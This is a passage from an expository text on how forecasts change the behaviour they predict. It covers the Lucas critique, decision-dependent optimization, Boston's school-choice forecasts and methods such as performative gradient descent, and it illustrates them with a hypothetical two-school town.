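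Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. Suppose the district knows that language programmes attract 60 extra applicants on average, and that the true figure varies between sites with a standard deviation of 20. If an estimate of 100 has an error with the same standard deviation, the district should move it halfway to the average, to 80. The adjustment can also change which site ranks first. If the error had a standard deviation of 40, the estimate of 100 would fall to 68. A rival estimate of 85 with an error standard deviation of only 10 would fall to 80 and rank higher.

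Another option is to set some data aside and use them only to evaluate the chosen plan. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers usually consider this wasteful, because the same data could have helped find a better plan.

| Why the plan disappoints | Typical pattern | What helps |
|---|---|---|
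| Families react to later forecasts | Right in the first year, then drifts | Allowing for the multiplier |
| Confounding | Wrong from the first year | Choosing some schools for improvement at random |
| Plans unlike any in the data | Wrong from the first year | Staying near plans the district has tried, or testing new ones |
| Optimizer's curse | Worse than predicted from the first year | Adjusting the estimates, or checking the winner on new data |

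Removing confounding may not correct the plan. If the district ran a one-year trial and chose the years for improvements at random, it would remove the confounding and correctly measure the direct effect as 0.2x, but its planner would still choose x = 0.5.

### The Lucas critique

Economists have argued about the naive planner's mistake since Robert Lucas set it out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). At the time, governments relied on large statistical models of the economy. In past data, unemployment tended to be lower when inflation was higher, a pattern known as the Phillips curve. Simulations with these models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation.

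Lucas replied that the pattern depended on surprise. In his example, businesses produce more when prices rise faster than they expected, because each one mistakes part of the general rise for extra demand for its own product. If the government raises inflation permanently, businesses come to expect it, and the extra output disappears.

The equations in an economic model describe how people behave, and people's behaviour depends on the policies they expect. A new policy therefore changes the equations that economists used to predict its effects. In Oak and Elm, the planner's equation is 0.6 − 0.2x. Its first term equals 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6, where the final 0.6 is the published forecast, so the term is not a fixed fact about the town's families. Once the naive plan has lowered the forecast to 0.4, the equation becomes 0.5 − 0.2x.

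Lucas stressed that accurate short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can evaluate policies. Forecasters stayed accurate partly by adjusting their models after each run of errors, much as Oak's district does when it retrains. Lucas also argued that behaviour sometimes changes immediately, as when a government announces a temporary tax surcharge, so analysts could not assume, as some defenders of the models hoped, that such changes would be slow enough to ignore for a year or so. Slow changes are also part of a policy's results, although analysts rarely counted them. A district would miss them if it judged the plan for Elm by its first year.

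The error can be large. In an illustrative calculation, Lucas reworked an estimate of how much a tax credit encourages businesses to invest. The original estimate implicitly treated the credit as permanent. If businesses instead expect it to be available about one year in six, they have a reason to invest while it lasts, and its effect is about 4.5 times as large.

*Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that most of the economists whose models Lucas attacked accepted his logic but doubted that it mattered much in practice. Alan Blinder blamed oil and food prices for the breakdown of the Phillips curve in the 1970s, and found no sign that the relevant behaviour had shifted. Otto Eckstein, who had co-founded a company that modelled the American economy, concluded that policy changes had been a minor source of forecasting errors. These economists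 were defending their own kind of work, but they were right that the argument alone cannot show how large the effect is. In the Oak and Elm case, too, the size of the effect depends on the size of b.

Lucas's followers assumed "rational expectations", meaning that people's forecasts are as good as those of the economist's own model. Lawrence Klein, a leading builder of the older models, instead wanted to survey people repeatedly about what they expected and build the answers into the model. A district could do the same by asking families how popular they think Oak will be.

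Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, work out when a fixed model is safe to use for forecasting. In their theory, people cannot observe a central bank's policy directly, so they infer it from the bank's actions. An intervention is "modest" if its effects stay well within their normal range, so people have little reason to think the policy has changed. They find that many of the actions the US Federal Reserve routinely considers are modest, and that a fixed model can forecast their effects reliably. They also find that a small but lasting intervention is more likely to make the model fail than a large but brief one.

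School improvements are usually meant to last, which makes them the riskier kind of change. Keeping the improvement small would not help the planner in Oak and Elm much either. Families there respond in proportion to any change in the forecast, so the naive calculation misses half of the long-run effect whether x is 0.5 or 0.05, although the smaller x involves fewer families.

A more recent reply avoids assumptions about how people form expectations. McKay and Wolf (2023), in *What Can Time-Series Regressions Tell Us about Policy Counterfactuals?*, prove that in a broad family of linear models, economists can predict the effects of a new policy rule if they have measured the effects of past surprise changes in policy and of past news about future policy. Oak and Elm is a simple analogue, since a planner who has measured the effect of an improvement (0.2) and the effect of a change in the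 forecast (0.5) can calculate the result of any plan without knowing why families respond as they do.

### Why standard optimisation methods leave out the reaction

In operations research, which covers problems such as routing and stock control, the naive procedure is called predict-then-optimise. A model predicts an unknown quantity y from known facts, and an algorithm then finds the decision z with the lowest cost c(z, ŷ), where ŷ is the prediction. According to *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026), this remains the dominant approach in many applications.

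In the standard version, as Sadana and colleagues set it out, y can depend on the known facts but not on z. This assumption is reasonable for a driver looking for the fastest route, since one car hardly affects the traffic. It also makes past data very useful, because a driver who has yesterday's travel times for every road can easily work out how long any other route would have taken.

Much recent research has tried to improve how the model learns. Suppose two routes take 20 and 21 minutes. Predictions of 21 and 20 are nearly right but lead to the slower route, while predictions of 30 and 40 are badly wrong but lead to the faster one. Decision-focused learning therefore trains a model to improve the resulting decisions instead of minimising its prediction errors. But *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) still defines the method for a single distribution of inputs and the quantities being predicted,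 which stays the same whatever anyone decides. The method would not have helped Oak and Elm's planner, because the first-year prediction was already perfect.

When outcomes depend on decisions, researchers call the uncertainty decision-dependent or endogenous. Cristian and colleagues explain that the usual training methods then fail because nobody knows what would have happened under a different decision. A district that made a small improvement to Elm cannot look up how many families would have applied after a large one. Cristian and colleagues instead train a model to predict the outcome as a function of the decision, so that the predicted cost of each past decision is close to its actual cost.

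Qu, Jia and You (2025), in *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing*, estimate a distribution of outcomes for each decision. They interpolate between the decisions in the data, then allow for error by considering every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the estimate. They choose the decision with the best worst-case expected result across these distributions. With enough data, the true distribution is very likely to be among those considered, so the method can guarantee a minimum expected revenue.

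Research that combines decision-dependent outcomes with data on individual circumstances is still fairly new. Sadana and colleagues called the literature "sparse" in 2023, and *Residuals-Based Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2024) called it "scarce".

Even these methods could reproduce the naive plan if the data covered too short a period. If the district recorded applications only in the first year after each improvement, a model would learn the direct effect of 0.2 and recommend x = 0.5. To avoid this, the district could use results from after the forecasts had settled, or include the published forecast among the model's inputs and look for a plan whose forecast comes true.

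### When the naive procedure is good enough

The naive plan overshoots by b/(1 − b) times the change the planner wanted. When b is 0.5, a planner who wants to move 100 families away from Oak eventually moves 200. When b is 0.1, the planner moves 111. If families chose independently, chance alone would typically change the number of applicants by about 16 from year to year, so the district would hardly notice the extra 11.

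The procedure is also safe if nobody reacts to the forecast, but keeping it private may not prevent reactions. Officials may still act on it, as at Cleveland High School, and families can learn how popular a school is from waitlists or from one another.

The naive procedure works better for one-off plans than for permanent ones, because its prediction for the first year is right. Suppose the district offers free buses to Elm for a single year, with the same direct effect as x = 0.5. That year, 500 families ask for Oak, as predicted. The buses still have some effect the next year, when the forecast is 0.5 and only 550 families ask for Oak, but demand then climbs back towards 600.

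A plan the district can easily change is less risky too. Suppose the planner solves for x again each year, holding the last published forecast fixed. The improvement is 0.5 for two years, then 0.25, 0.125, 0.19 and 0.28, and it eventually settles at 0.25. From the fourth year on, Oak's share stays within 2 points of the target. The district could adjust a bus timetable this way, but not a new building.

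A naive planner can often choose correctly between plans of the same cost. If a science programme draws more families to Elm in the first year than a music programme would, it will also draw more in the long run, because the multiplier is the same for both. The multiplier matters when the district decides how large the programme should be.

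## The Boston test of predicted school choices

In January 2014, thousands of Boston families ranked schools under a new assignment plan. The city had chosen the plan based partly on forecasts by Parag Pathak and Peng Shi, who had fitted a model to families' past choices and used it to predict what they would choose from a different set of schools. They published updated forecasts before the application deadline. *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?* (Pathak and Shi, 2018) compares those forecasts with the choices families made. The method assumed that behaviour estimated under one policy would continue under another, which is the assumption Lucas had criticised.

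### How Boston chose its plan

From 1988 to 2013, Boston had three zones for elementary schools. Families could rank any school in their zone, any school within a mile of home and a few citywide schools. Mayor Thomas Menino wanted children to attend schools closer to home, partly to reduce the cost of busing. In September 2012, the school district proposed splitting the city into 6, 9, 11 or 23 zones, or assigning children purely by neighbourhood. The proposals met widespread criticism, and the city delayed its decision so that Pathak and Shi could forecast the effects of each option.

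In *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*, Pathak and Shi (2013) reran the 2012 admissions round under different plans. They kept the 2012 applicants, schools and seats, and changed only which schools each family could choose. They warned that quite different families might apply after a reform. Their research group at MIT took no position on which plan was best.

The city adopted the Home-Based plan, which Shi had designed separately from the report. The plan replaced the zones with a list of schools for each address. The district sorted schools into tiers by test results. Families could choose any school within a mile, the two closest Tier 1 schools, the four closest in Tiers 1 and 2, the six closest in Tiers 1 to 3, and a few others. Children enter the system mainly in K1, an optional year, or in K2, when compulsory schooling begins. For the average K1 applicant, the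 plan kept about nine of the old options, removed sixteen and added two or three.

*Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (Pathak and Shi, 2014) gives forecasts for the new plan and lists the outcomes that Pathak and Shi would check. This advance commitment prevented them from trying several models afterwards and reporting only the one that fitted best.

### The logit model of school choice

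A discrete choice model predicts which of several options a person will pick. Pathak and Shi mainly used the multinomial logit model, which assumes that family i gets a utility from school j of

uᵢⱼ = δⱼ + β₁xᵢⱼ₁ + β₂xᵢⱼ₂ + … + εᵢⱼ.

The school effect δⱼ covers a school's general appeal to families, such as its reputation, safety and teachers. Each x is a fact about the family and the school together, such as the walking distance between them or whether an older sibling goes there, and each β is the weight families put on that fact. The last term, εᵢⱼ, is random personal taste.

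Let Vᵢⱼ be the utility without the random term. If the random tastes follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the probability that family i puts school j first is

exp(Vᵢⱼ) / (the sum of exp(Vᵢₗ) over every school l on the family's menu).

Applying the formula again to the remaining schools gives the second choice, and so on down the list.

Suppose a menu contains only Oak, with a school effect of 0.405, and Elm, with a school effect of 0. For a family that lives equally far from both, exp(0.405) is 1.5 and exp(0) is 1, so the probability of choosing Oak is 1.5/2.5, or 60%. In the 2013 Boston estimates, an extra mile of walking lowers utility by about 0.55 for a white family in a neighbourhood with a median income of $50,000. If Oak is a mile further away than Elm, its utility for such a family drops to −0.145 and the probability of choosing it falls to 46%. An older sibling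 at a school adds 2.1 to that school's utility. If the two schools are equally far away and the sibling goes to Elm, the probability of choosing Oak is about 16%.

Feedback can be hidden in the school effect. Oak's 0.405 partly reflects the published forecast of 0.6. If the district had published 0.4 instead, half the town's families would have asked for Oak, and the same model would have estimated a school effect of 0. A planner who treats 0.405 as permanent makes the same mistake as the naive planner.

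The plain logit model can also misjudge what happens when a menu changes. Suppose a third school, Ash, opens, and is as popular as Oak and no further away. The model predicts that Ash will draw families from Oak and Elm in proportion to their shares, so Oak falls from 60% to 37.5% and Elm from 40% to 25%. But if Oak and Ash both have high test scores and Elm does not, Ash should attract a larger proportion of Oak's families than of Elm's. The mixed logit model allows for this by letting the weights on distance, test scores and some other features vary between families. A family that prefers Oak then probably cares more than most about test scores, so it is more likely than a family that prefers Elm to switch to Ash.

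Pathak and Shi compared both models with a rule of thumb that needs no estimation. Under this rule, a family ranks the child's current school first, then any school a sibling attends. Children still learning English prefer programmes designed for them. Families rank the remaining schools by tier, and within a tier by walking distance. District staff had used similar ideas in their own analysis.

### From predicted choices to seats

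Each forecast is an average over 1,000 simulated admissions rounds. A round has four steps:

1. Draw a set of applicants, using the previous four years to predict how many will come from each neighbourhood.
2. Use the choice model to rank the schools on each child's menu, and keep the top ten.
3. Give each child a lottery number and run deferred acceptance with the previous year's number of seats.
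4. Record three outcomes for each of 14 neighbourhoods.

One outcome is access to quality, the average chance that a child would get into a Tier 1 or Tier 2 school if they ranked all such schools on their menu first and everyone else's lists stayed the same. The other two are the average walking distance to the assigned school and the number of children left without a seat after the main round.

All three depend on who else applies, so even a perfect model of choices can give a poor forecast if the planner is wrong about who will apply.

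### How accurate the forecasts were

To measure error, Pathak and Shi squared each neighbourhood's error, added the squares and took the square root. The table shows their figures divided by √14, which gives a typical error for one neighbourhood.

| Outcome | Logit, forecast applicants | Rule of thumb, forecast applicants | Logit, actual applicants | Rule of thumb, actual applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
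| Access, K1 (percentage points) | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.3 | 5.9 |
| Access, K2 (percentage points) | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Distance, K1 (miles) | 0.051 | 0.091 | 0.040 | 0.056 |
| Distance, K2 (miles) | 0.035 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.040 |
| Unassigned, K1 (children) | 5.9 | 8.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Unassigned, K2 (children) | 11.0 | 9.1 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

In the original forecasts, the logit model clearly beat the rule of thumb for K1. For K2, the rule did about as well, and was slightly better on access and unassigned children. This surprised Pathak and Shi, who had expected the logit model to win in both grades. It had won almost every comparison when they used 2012 data to predict 2013, before the reform.

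When Pathak and Shi replaced the forecast applicants with the children who actually applied, the logit model did better on all six measures. The rule of thumb had done well for K2 partly by luck, because its errors about choices had offset the errors about applicants. With the actual applicants, its error on K2 access rose from 3.5 points to 5.9.

Three things had gone wrong with the forecast of applicants:

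- **Children already in the district.** Pathak and Shi expected 1,482 children to continue into K2, and 2,051 did. They had misunderstood how the district relabels programmes when children move up a grade.
- **New applicants.** They expected 2,652 for K1 and 2,196 for K2. Only 2,313 and 1,875 applied, although numbers had been rising in earlier years.
- **English learners.** They expected 31% of K2 applicants to qualify for English-learner programmes, but only 15% did, because another office in the district had changed the language test.

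They conclude that much of the original error came from predicting the wrong number of children in each neighbourhood. To check, they combined the real choices of new applicants with the forecast numbers. For K1, the error in unassigned children was 5.9, the same as in the original forecast, which fits their conclusion. For K2, the error fell from 11.0 to 4.0. For K2, therefore, misjudging what kind of children would apply, including how many were English learners, seems to have mattered more than misjudging their number.

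The predictions of access in K2 had another source of error. Using the actual applicants reduced the error only from 4.0 to 3.2 points. The error fell to 1.9 points when the researchers also refitted the model and used the number of schools each family listed instead of assuming ten.

Refitting the logit model to the 2014 choices without correcting the length of the lists barely improved its predictions. The error on access was 1.9 points for K1 and 3.5 for K2, slightly larger than with the old estimates. The mixed logit model took far more computing and performed almost identically to the plain one. Pathak and Shi think the two models performed alike because the data on each family were already detailed and included the walking distance to every school.

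None of the models predicted individual families' choices well. The logit model got the first choice wrong for 54% of K1 applicants, compared with 59% for the rule of thumb and 93% for random guessing. Refitting reduced the logit model's error rate to 49%. The model was more useful for predicting each school's share of first choices in each neighbourhood. About 20% of K1 first choices would have had to move to another school for its predicted shares to match the actual ones, compared with 41% for the rule of thumb.

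### Would better forecasts have led to another plan?

A forecast can be inaccurate and still rank the plans correctly. Pathak and Shi compared eight plans on the three outcomes, across neighbourhoods and grades. Their benchmark was the refitted logit model with the actual 2014 applicants. The old logit model got 16% of the comparisons between plans wrong with the old applicants, but only 5% wrong with the actual applicants. The rule of thumb with the old applicants got 32% wrong, while guessing would get half wrong.

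Some local differences were large. In Allston-Brighton, a neighbourhood in the west of the city, K1 access under the Home-Based plan was 96% in the simulation with 2013 applicants, higher than under four of the five zone plans. In the benchmark it was 78%, lower than under all five zone plans. Pathak and Shi conclude that Boston might have chosen another plan if it had forecast more accurately who would apply.

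Boston tried only one of the new plans, so the benchmark comes from a logit model rather than observed results. This probably favours the logit forecasts over the rule of thumb. The benchmark also assumes that the same children would have applied under every plan. If a plan with fewer good schools on some menus had driven families away, the comparison would not show it.

### Did the plan change families' behaviour?

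Families' preferences between schools appear to have been fairly stable. The old model predicted choices almost as well as the refitted one, even though the plan gave families very different sets of schools to choose from and a new website showed each school's tier next to its name. The share of K1 families who put a Tier 1 school first was no higher than the logit model had predicted, and for K2 it was only a few percentage points higher.

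The estimated basic weight on a mile of walking went from −0.40 to −0.56, while the estimated bonus for living within a mile of a school fell from 0.40 to 0.13. Both measure the appeal of nearby schools, so the changes partly offset each other. Pathak and Shi found that several changes in the estimates were statistically significant but made little difference to the outcomes they were forecasting.

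The test covers only the first year, and the naive plan for Oak and Elm also looked perfect in its first year. If Boston's plan changed a school's reputation, families might not respond until later. The model also uses each school's racial make-up, which one new class barely changes in a school with at least six grades. Any reaction to a changing mix of classmates would therefore build up over several years.

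The study also provides little evidence about how families respond to a published forecast. It tested whether preferences estimated from one menu could predict choices from another. Nobody varied what families were told about demand, so the results give no estimate of a response strength like Oak and Elm's b.

The shortage of new applicants, 13% below the forecast for K1 and 15% below for K2, is the part of the forecasting error that could most plausibly be a reaction to the plan. Boston may have had fewer young children that year, or more families may have chosen charter schools, private schools or other districts. Pathak and Shi say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right, and that a reliable count of children of the right age would help.

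Such a count would still not show whether the plan was responsible, since families might have left for another reason, such as a charter school opening nearby. It would be more informative to compare neighbourhoods where the plan removed many good options with neighbourhoods where it removed few. In the published figures, each neighbourhood's share of applicants was within half a percentage point of the forecast, so there is no sign of a mass departure from one part of the city. But these figures might not reveal a smaller local effect or a similar reaction across the whole city.

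Assignments may also affect which applicants enrol. O'Brien, Hill and Contreras (2018), in *An Evaluation of Equity in the Boston Public Schools' Home-Based Assignment Policy*, report that about 20% of white and 15% of Latino children who entered the kindergarten lottery for 2014–15 did not enrol, compared with about 5% of Black and Asian children. They think families who do not enrol have often failed to get a school they wanted. They give no comparable figures for the old plan, so this does not show that the reform increased departures. An assignment plan could still change the district's population in this way, and the choice model cannot predict such departures because it covers only choices between the district's own schools.

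### A favourable case for the model

Boston was an easier test than many districts would face. In an earlier draft of *How Well Do Structural Demand Models Work?*, Pathak and Shi (2017) called the setting "in many respects the ideal" for this kind of model. They had families' ranked lists, not just their first choices, and knew where the families lived. The reform mainly changed which schools families could choose from and left the schools themselves alone.

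The assignment system also helped because Boston had used a strategy-proof mechanism since 2005 and told families to list schools in their true order of preference. Pathak and Shi could therefore assume that families did so. Che and colleagues explain that preferences are harder to infer where families have a reason to rank strategically. Under immediate acceptance, for example, a new plan could change families' lists without changing their preferences, by changing which schools they expect to be full.

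*Reinterpreting demand estimation* (2025) shows that a widely used family of market demand models assumes the same relationship between possible outcomes in every market. It also shows that researchers cannot predict what a change would do in a particular market without this strong assumption. A good result in Boston is therefore limited evidence about a city where families might respond differently.

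Pathak and Shi write that accurate prediction of a reform's results remains "an elusive goal", even with such good data and a fairly simple reform. They recommend repeating a forecast with different assumptions about who will apply and reporting whether the conclusion changes. For Oak and Elm, a planner could try 900 and 1,100 families as well as 1,000. If 60% ask for Oak each time, Oak will be 40 seats short in the smallest case and 160 short in the largest. An improvement to Elm that balances the schools for 1,000 families might be too large or too small, even if the planner has judged families' preferences perfectly.

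### What the plan achieved

O'Brien and colleagues studied the plan's first three years. The plan cut the average kindergarten menu from about 30 schools to about 15, and the longest quarter of kindergarten journeys became about half a mile shorter each way. Schools also became somewhat less mixed by race and neighbourhood. Pathak and Shi had reported in 2013 that smaller menus of nearby schools would shorten journeys but might reduce diversity.

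The 2013 report also forecast that smaller menus would keep more neighbours together at the same school. O'Brien and colleagues found that the average neighbourhood sent its children to as many schools as before. The two studies used different measures, so this is only a rough test of the forecast, but the plan did not create the neighbourhood schools its supporters wanted. The evaluation of journeys and school make-up compares years before and after the reform, so other changes in the city may have contributed to the results.

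Access to good schools remained unequal under the plan, as it had been under the old zones. The plan guaranteed each family a minimum number of highly rated schools on its menu, but did not account for how many other children had the same schools on theirs. O'Brien and colleagues therefore divided each school's seats by the number of menus it appeared on, then added up the results for every school on a child's menu. A school with 40 seats that appears on 400 menus adds 0.1 to the total. For Tier 1 kindergartens, the average total was 0.19 for Black children, 0.31 for Latino children, 0.40 for white children and 0.54 for Asian children. Black children had almost as many Tier 1 schools on their menus as the average child, 2.4 compared with 2.7, but lived in areas where many more children were competing for the seats.

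## Measuring the response and optimising for it

Boston's records cannot show how strongly families react to a forecast. To measure this, a district has to compare what similar families do under different forecasts. It can then use the result to look for the best forecast or plan. Since 2021, computer scientists have proposed several methods for this search, which differ mainly in what the district must already know and how many new forecasts it must try.

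### Why one forecast reveals nothing about the response

Suppose Oak and Elm's district has published a forecast of 0.6 every year, and 60% of families have asked for Oak every year. The formula 0.3 + 0.5θ fits these records perfectly, but so do 0.9 − 0.5θ and 1.32 − 1.2θ, under which a higher forecast drives families away from Oak. The records would also look the same if families ignored the forecast. More years of the same forecast would not help the district choose between these possibilities, and retraining that has settled produces the same forecast every year.

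Giving each family its own forecast may not help a district measure the effect of its forecasts either. Suppose the district forecasts that 63% of families on Oak's side of town will ask for Oak and 37% of those on Elm's side will, and both forecasts come true. Where families live might account for 20 points of the 26-point gap and the forecasts for 6, or the other way round. The district cannot tell, because every family on Oak's side saw the higher forecast and every family on Elm's side saw the lower one.

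*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that whenever a predictor always gives the same forecast to people with the same features, data gathered under it cannot identify the forecast's effect without further assumptions. The data contain no people with the same features but different forecasts, which statisticians call a lack of overlap.

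A district that ignores the effect of its forecasts incurs extra loss when it changes its predictor. If the response is linear and the loss is squared error, the extra loss equals the square of the response strength times the average squared change in the forecasts, so doubling the changes quadruples the extra loss.

### Predicting from predictions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues study a remedy they call "predicting from predictions", in which a second model predicts a person's outcome from their features and the forecast they received. The aim is to learn the average outcome for people with features x if the forecaster sets their forecast to ŷ. With that function, a district could estimate the effect of a new predictor before deploying it, by feeding in the forecasts the predictor would give.

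The second model learns the right function only if something in the data separates the effect of the forecast from the effect of the features. The simplest way to achieve this is for the district to add a small random amount to each family's forecast. Families with identical features then see different forecasts, and the district can compare their choices.

Another condition is that the predictor is a more complicated function of the features than their direct effect is. Suppose a family's interest in Oak depends on its distance x from the school and on its forecast ŷ, and equals px + bŷ. If the district's predictor is ŷ = qx² + rx, then interest equals (p + br)x + bqx². Distance alone would produce a straight line, so any curve must come from the forecast. The district knows q, so it can calculate b from the size of the curve. If q is zero, there is no curve and the method fails. It also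 fails if the direct effect of distance is itself curved, because the district would attribute that curve to the forecast and the data would not reveal the mistake.

The third condition is that forecasts change in steps while the features vary smoothly, as when a warning appears only above a certain risk. Any sudden change in behaviour at the step must then be due to the forecast.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on census records of income, using simulated responses to predictions. When any one of the three conditions held, the second model did about as well as one trained on data from the new predictor itself. When none held, including old forecasts as inputs made its predictions worse than leaving them out, because it attributed all of the features' effects to the forecasts.

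### Randomised forecasts and warning thresholds

Random noise identifies the response only over the range it covers. If a district shifts families' displayed chances by up to 5 points, it learns how families respond when a chance looks 5 points better, but not when it looks 30 points better. In the simulations, even slight noise was enough to identify a linear response, but with limited data the errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a predictor gradually and measuring again after each step.

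Families would have good reason to object to deliberately inaccurate odds. The equivalent in lending would be assigning interest rates at random, which regulation prevents. The Chilean and Mexican experiments avoided this problem by randomising who received accurate information. Such a trial measures the effect of being informed, not the effect of receiving a forecast of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

A threshold makes it possible to measure how families respond to a prediction without showing anyone inaccurate numbers. Economists call the comparison of Chilean families just above and just below the 30% warning line a regression discontinuity design. New York's bars would allow the same kind of comparison at each of their two boundaries, if the city keeps a record of the exact chances used to set the bars.

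The result holds for families near the warning threshold. To apply it to everyone, a district must assume that the warning's effect adds to the effects of a family's other characteristics, and so is the same for every family. That seems doubtful for school choice. A warning may surprise a family with a 31% risk that thought it was safe, while a family with a 90% risk may already know its risk is high.

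### Why competing applicants call for randomising whole areas

All these designs assume that one person's forecast does not affect anyone else's outcome. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that when it does, changing one person's forecast has a different effect, even on that person, from deploying a new predictor for everyone. In school choice, the difference is large because applicants compete for seats.

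Suppose the district sends a message encouraging applications to Oak to a random half of its 1,000 families. Of the families who receive it, 70% apply, compared with 50% of the others. Oak has 500 seats for these 600 applicants, so five in six get in. About 58% of the encouraged families and 42% of the others end up at Oak, so the message seems to raise a family's chance of a seat by 17 percentage points. But the trial only measured how seats shifted from families who did not receive the message to families who did. Oak would admit 500 children whether the district sent the message to everyone or to nobody.

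Applications can be misleading in the same way if families talk to each other. Suppose the response strength of 0.5 is made up of 0.3 from a family's own forecast and 0.2 from the average forecast in the town, which the family hears about from neighbours. The district shows a forecast of 0.7 to half the families and 0.5 to the rest. In the first group 63% ask for Oak, and in the second 57%. The district divides the difference of 0.06 in applications by the difference of 0.2 in forecasts and concludes that b is 0.3. It would then choose an improvement of x = 0.35 for Elm, when 0.25 is enough, and in the long run only 460 families would ask for Oak.

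The solution is to randomise whole areas that do not share schools. If some towns publish 0.7 and others 0.5, the shares are 65% and 55%, which gives the correct b of 0.5. The comparison also shows what happens to seats when everyone in a town sees the same forecast. Districts could also show forecasts to a different proportion of families in each town, which would separate the effect of a family's own forecast from that of its neighbours' forecasts.

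Assigning forecasts by town makes the estimate less precise, because a new housing estate or a bad inspection report affects a whole town at once. 1,000 families in one town therefore provide little more information than a single observation. Suppose 20 towns take part, ten with each forecast, and causes unrelated to the forecasts make their shares vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The estimate of b then has a standard error of about 0.11, so if the true value is 0.5, the estimate could easily be 0.35 or 0.65. If demand varied as much from year to year, one town that alternated between the two forecasts would need 20 years to reach the same precision.

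### Following the whole slope

A district that knows something about the response can search for the forecast with the lowest performative risk, which for Oak and Elm is 1.0. It could also include another aim in the loss, such as filling both schools. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that this search generally requires information about the whole distribution map, even when the map is very smooth.

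One approach is to correct the gradient steps that some retraining methods use. For Oak and Elm, the slope of the performative risk has two parts:

PR′(θ) = 2(θ − m(θ)) + b(1 − 2θ).

The first part is the slope if families' choices stay fixed. The second comes from families who change their choices. A family that switches from Elm to Oak changes its loss from θ² to (1 − θ)², a difference of 1 − 2θ, and the second part is this difference multiplied by b, the rate at which families switch. At the stable forecast of 0.6, the first part is zero and the second is −0.1. Ordinary gradient steps use only the first part, so they stop at 0.6. With both parts, the district would see that the risk is still falling and continue to 1.0.

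*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) calls this method performative gradient descent. It begins with a few ordinary gradient steps, then compares the results of past deployments to estimate how the population moves. For Oak and Elm, the estimate is the change in the share divided by the change in the forecast, as in Hardt's shortcut.

To use the method, the modeller must know the general form of the data, such as a bell curve whose centre moves by an unknown amount, and must have at least as many past deployments as the predictor has parameters. The main theorem covers a predictor with one parameter and assumes that the performative risk is convex. Under these conditions, the method comes close to the lowest performative risk, and the remaining gap depends on how accurately the modeller can measure the population after each deployment.

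The district needs steps large enough to measure the response but small enough to keep its forecasts accurate. Suppose unrelated causes move Oak's share by 2 points in a typical year. If the district compares forecasts of 0.50 and 0.52, the standard error of its estimate of b is about 1.4, too large for the estimate to be useful. If it compares 0.4 and 0.8, the standard error is only 0.07, but the district has to publish two forecasts it knows are wrong. When the response is curved, a large step also gives only an average slope, which may differ from the slope at the current forecast.

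Slow reactions cause a further error. If families make only half of their response in the first year, raising the forecast from 0.6 to 0.8 raises that year's share from 60% to 65%, and the district would estimate b as 0.25. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, developed a version for populations that take time to adapt. They prove that it converges and report that it substantially outperformed earlier methods in experiments.

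### When a downhill search is safe

Any method that moves downhill can stop in the wrong place if the risk has more than one low point. Miller and colleagues found conditions that rule this out. The first, mixture dominance, applies when a district publishes the average of two forecasts. For any fixed predictor, the loss on the resulting population must be no higher than the loss on a mixture of the populations that the two forecasts would produce separately. Oak and Elm meet this condition exactly. Forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 lead to shares of 50% and 70%, which average 60%, and the average forecast of 0.6 also leads to 60%.

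If mixture dominance holds, the performative risk is convex whenever

ε ≤ γ/(2β).

Here γ and β are the properties of the loss that appear in the retraining theorem, and the limit is half the limit below which retraining is guaranteed to converge. For Oak and Elm, γ and β are both 2, so the limit is 0.5. The town's sensitivity is exactly 0.5 too, which is why its risk, 0.3 − 0.1θ, is a straight line.

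Just beyond the threshold, retraining can lead to the worst possible forecast. In a town where the share is 0.2 + 0.6θ, retraining converges to 0.5. This forecast exactly matches the share it produces, but its risk of 0.25 is the highest of any forecast. Forecasts of 0 and 1 both have a risk of 0.20. Miller and colleagues construct a similar example in which the stable predictor can be made arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

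The risk can be convex even when the sensitivity is above the limit. In the town where the share is 1.32 − 1.2θ, ε is 1.2, but the risk is still convex because families move away from the forecast. If a district cares only about the total and uses the loss (m(θ) − θ)², its risk is convex for any linear response, however strong.

### Modelling the response first

Miller and colleagues also propose a two-stage method that separates measuring from optimising. In the first stage, the district deploys randomly chosen predictors and fits a linear model to the results. In the second, it assumes this model is correct and calculates the best predictor without further deployments. For Oak and Elm, if there were no noise, two years with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.8 would be enough to find both coefficients, 0.3 and 0.5.

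The guarantee applies when the risk is convex and the predictor shifts the data by an amount linear in its parameters. To come within Δ of the lowest risk with d parameters, the method needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ, while general trial-and-error methods need a number proportional to d²/Δ². With five parameters and a target of 0.01, these ratios are 500 and 250,000. Each sample in the first stage of the two-stage method comes from a new deployment. In a simulation of credit scoring, the two-stage method needed a few thousand samples, while a trial-and-error method had not finished after a million.

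Families' responses are unlikely to be exactly linear. *Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) examines how much harm a wrong model of such responses does. Let e be the largest error, over all possible predictors, in the model's estimate of the performative risk.

1. The predictor that the district chooses has the lowest risk in the model, so the model rates it at least as highly as the truly best one.
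2. The true risk of the chosen predictor is at most e above the model's estimate.
3. The model's estimate for the truly best predictor is at most e above its true risk.
4. The chosen predictor's risk is therefore at most 2e above the lowest possible.

One part of e comes from limited data. To halve this part, a district needs about four times as much data, however many parameters the predictor has. The other part comes from using the wrong kind of model, and no amount of data removes it.

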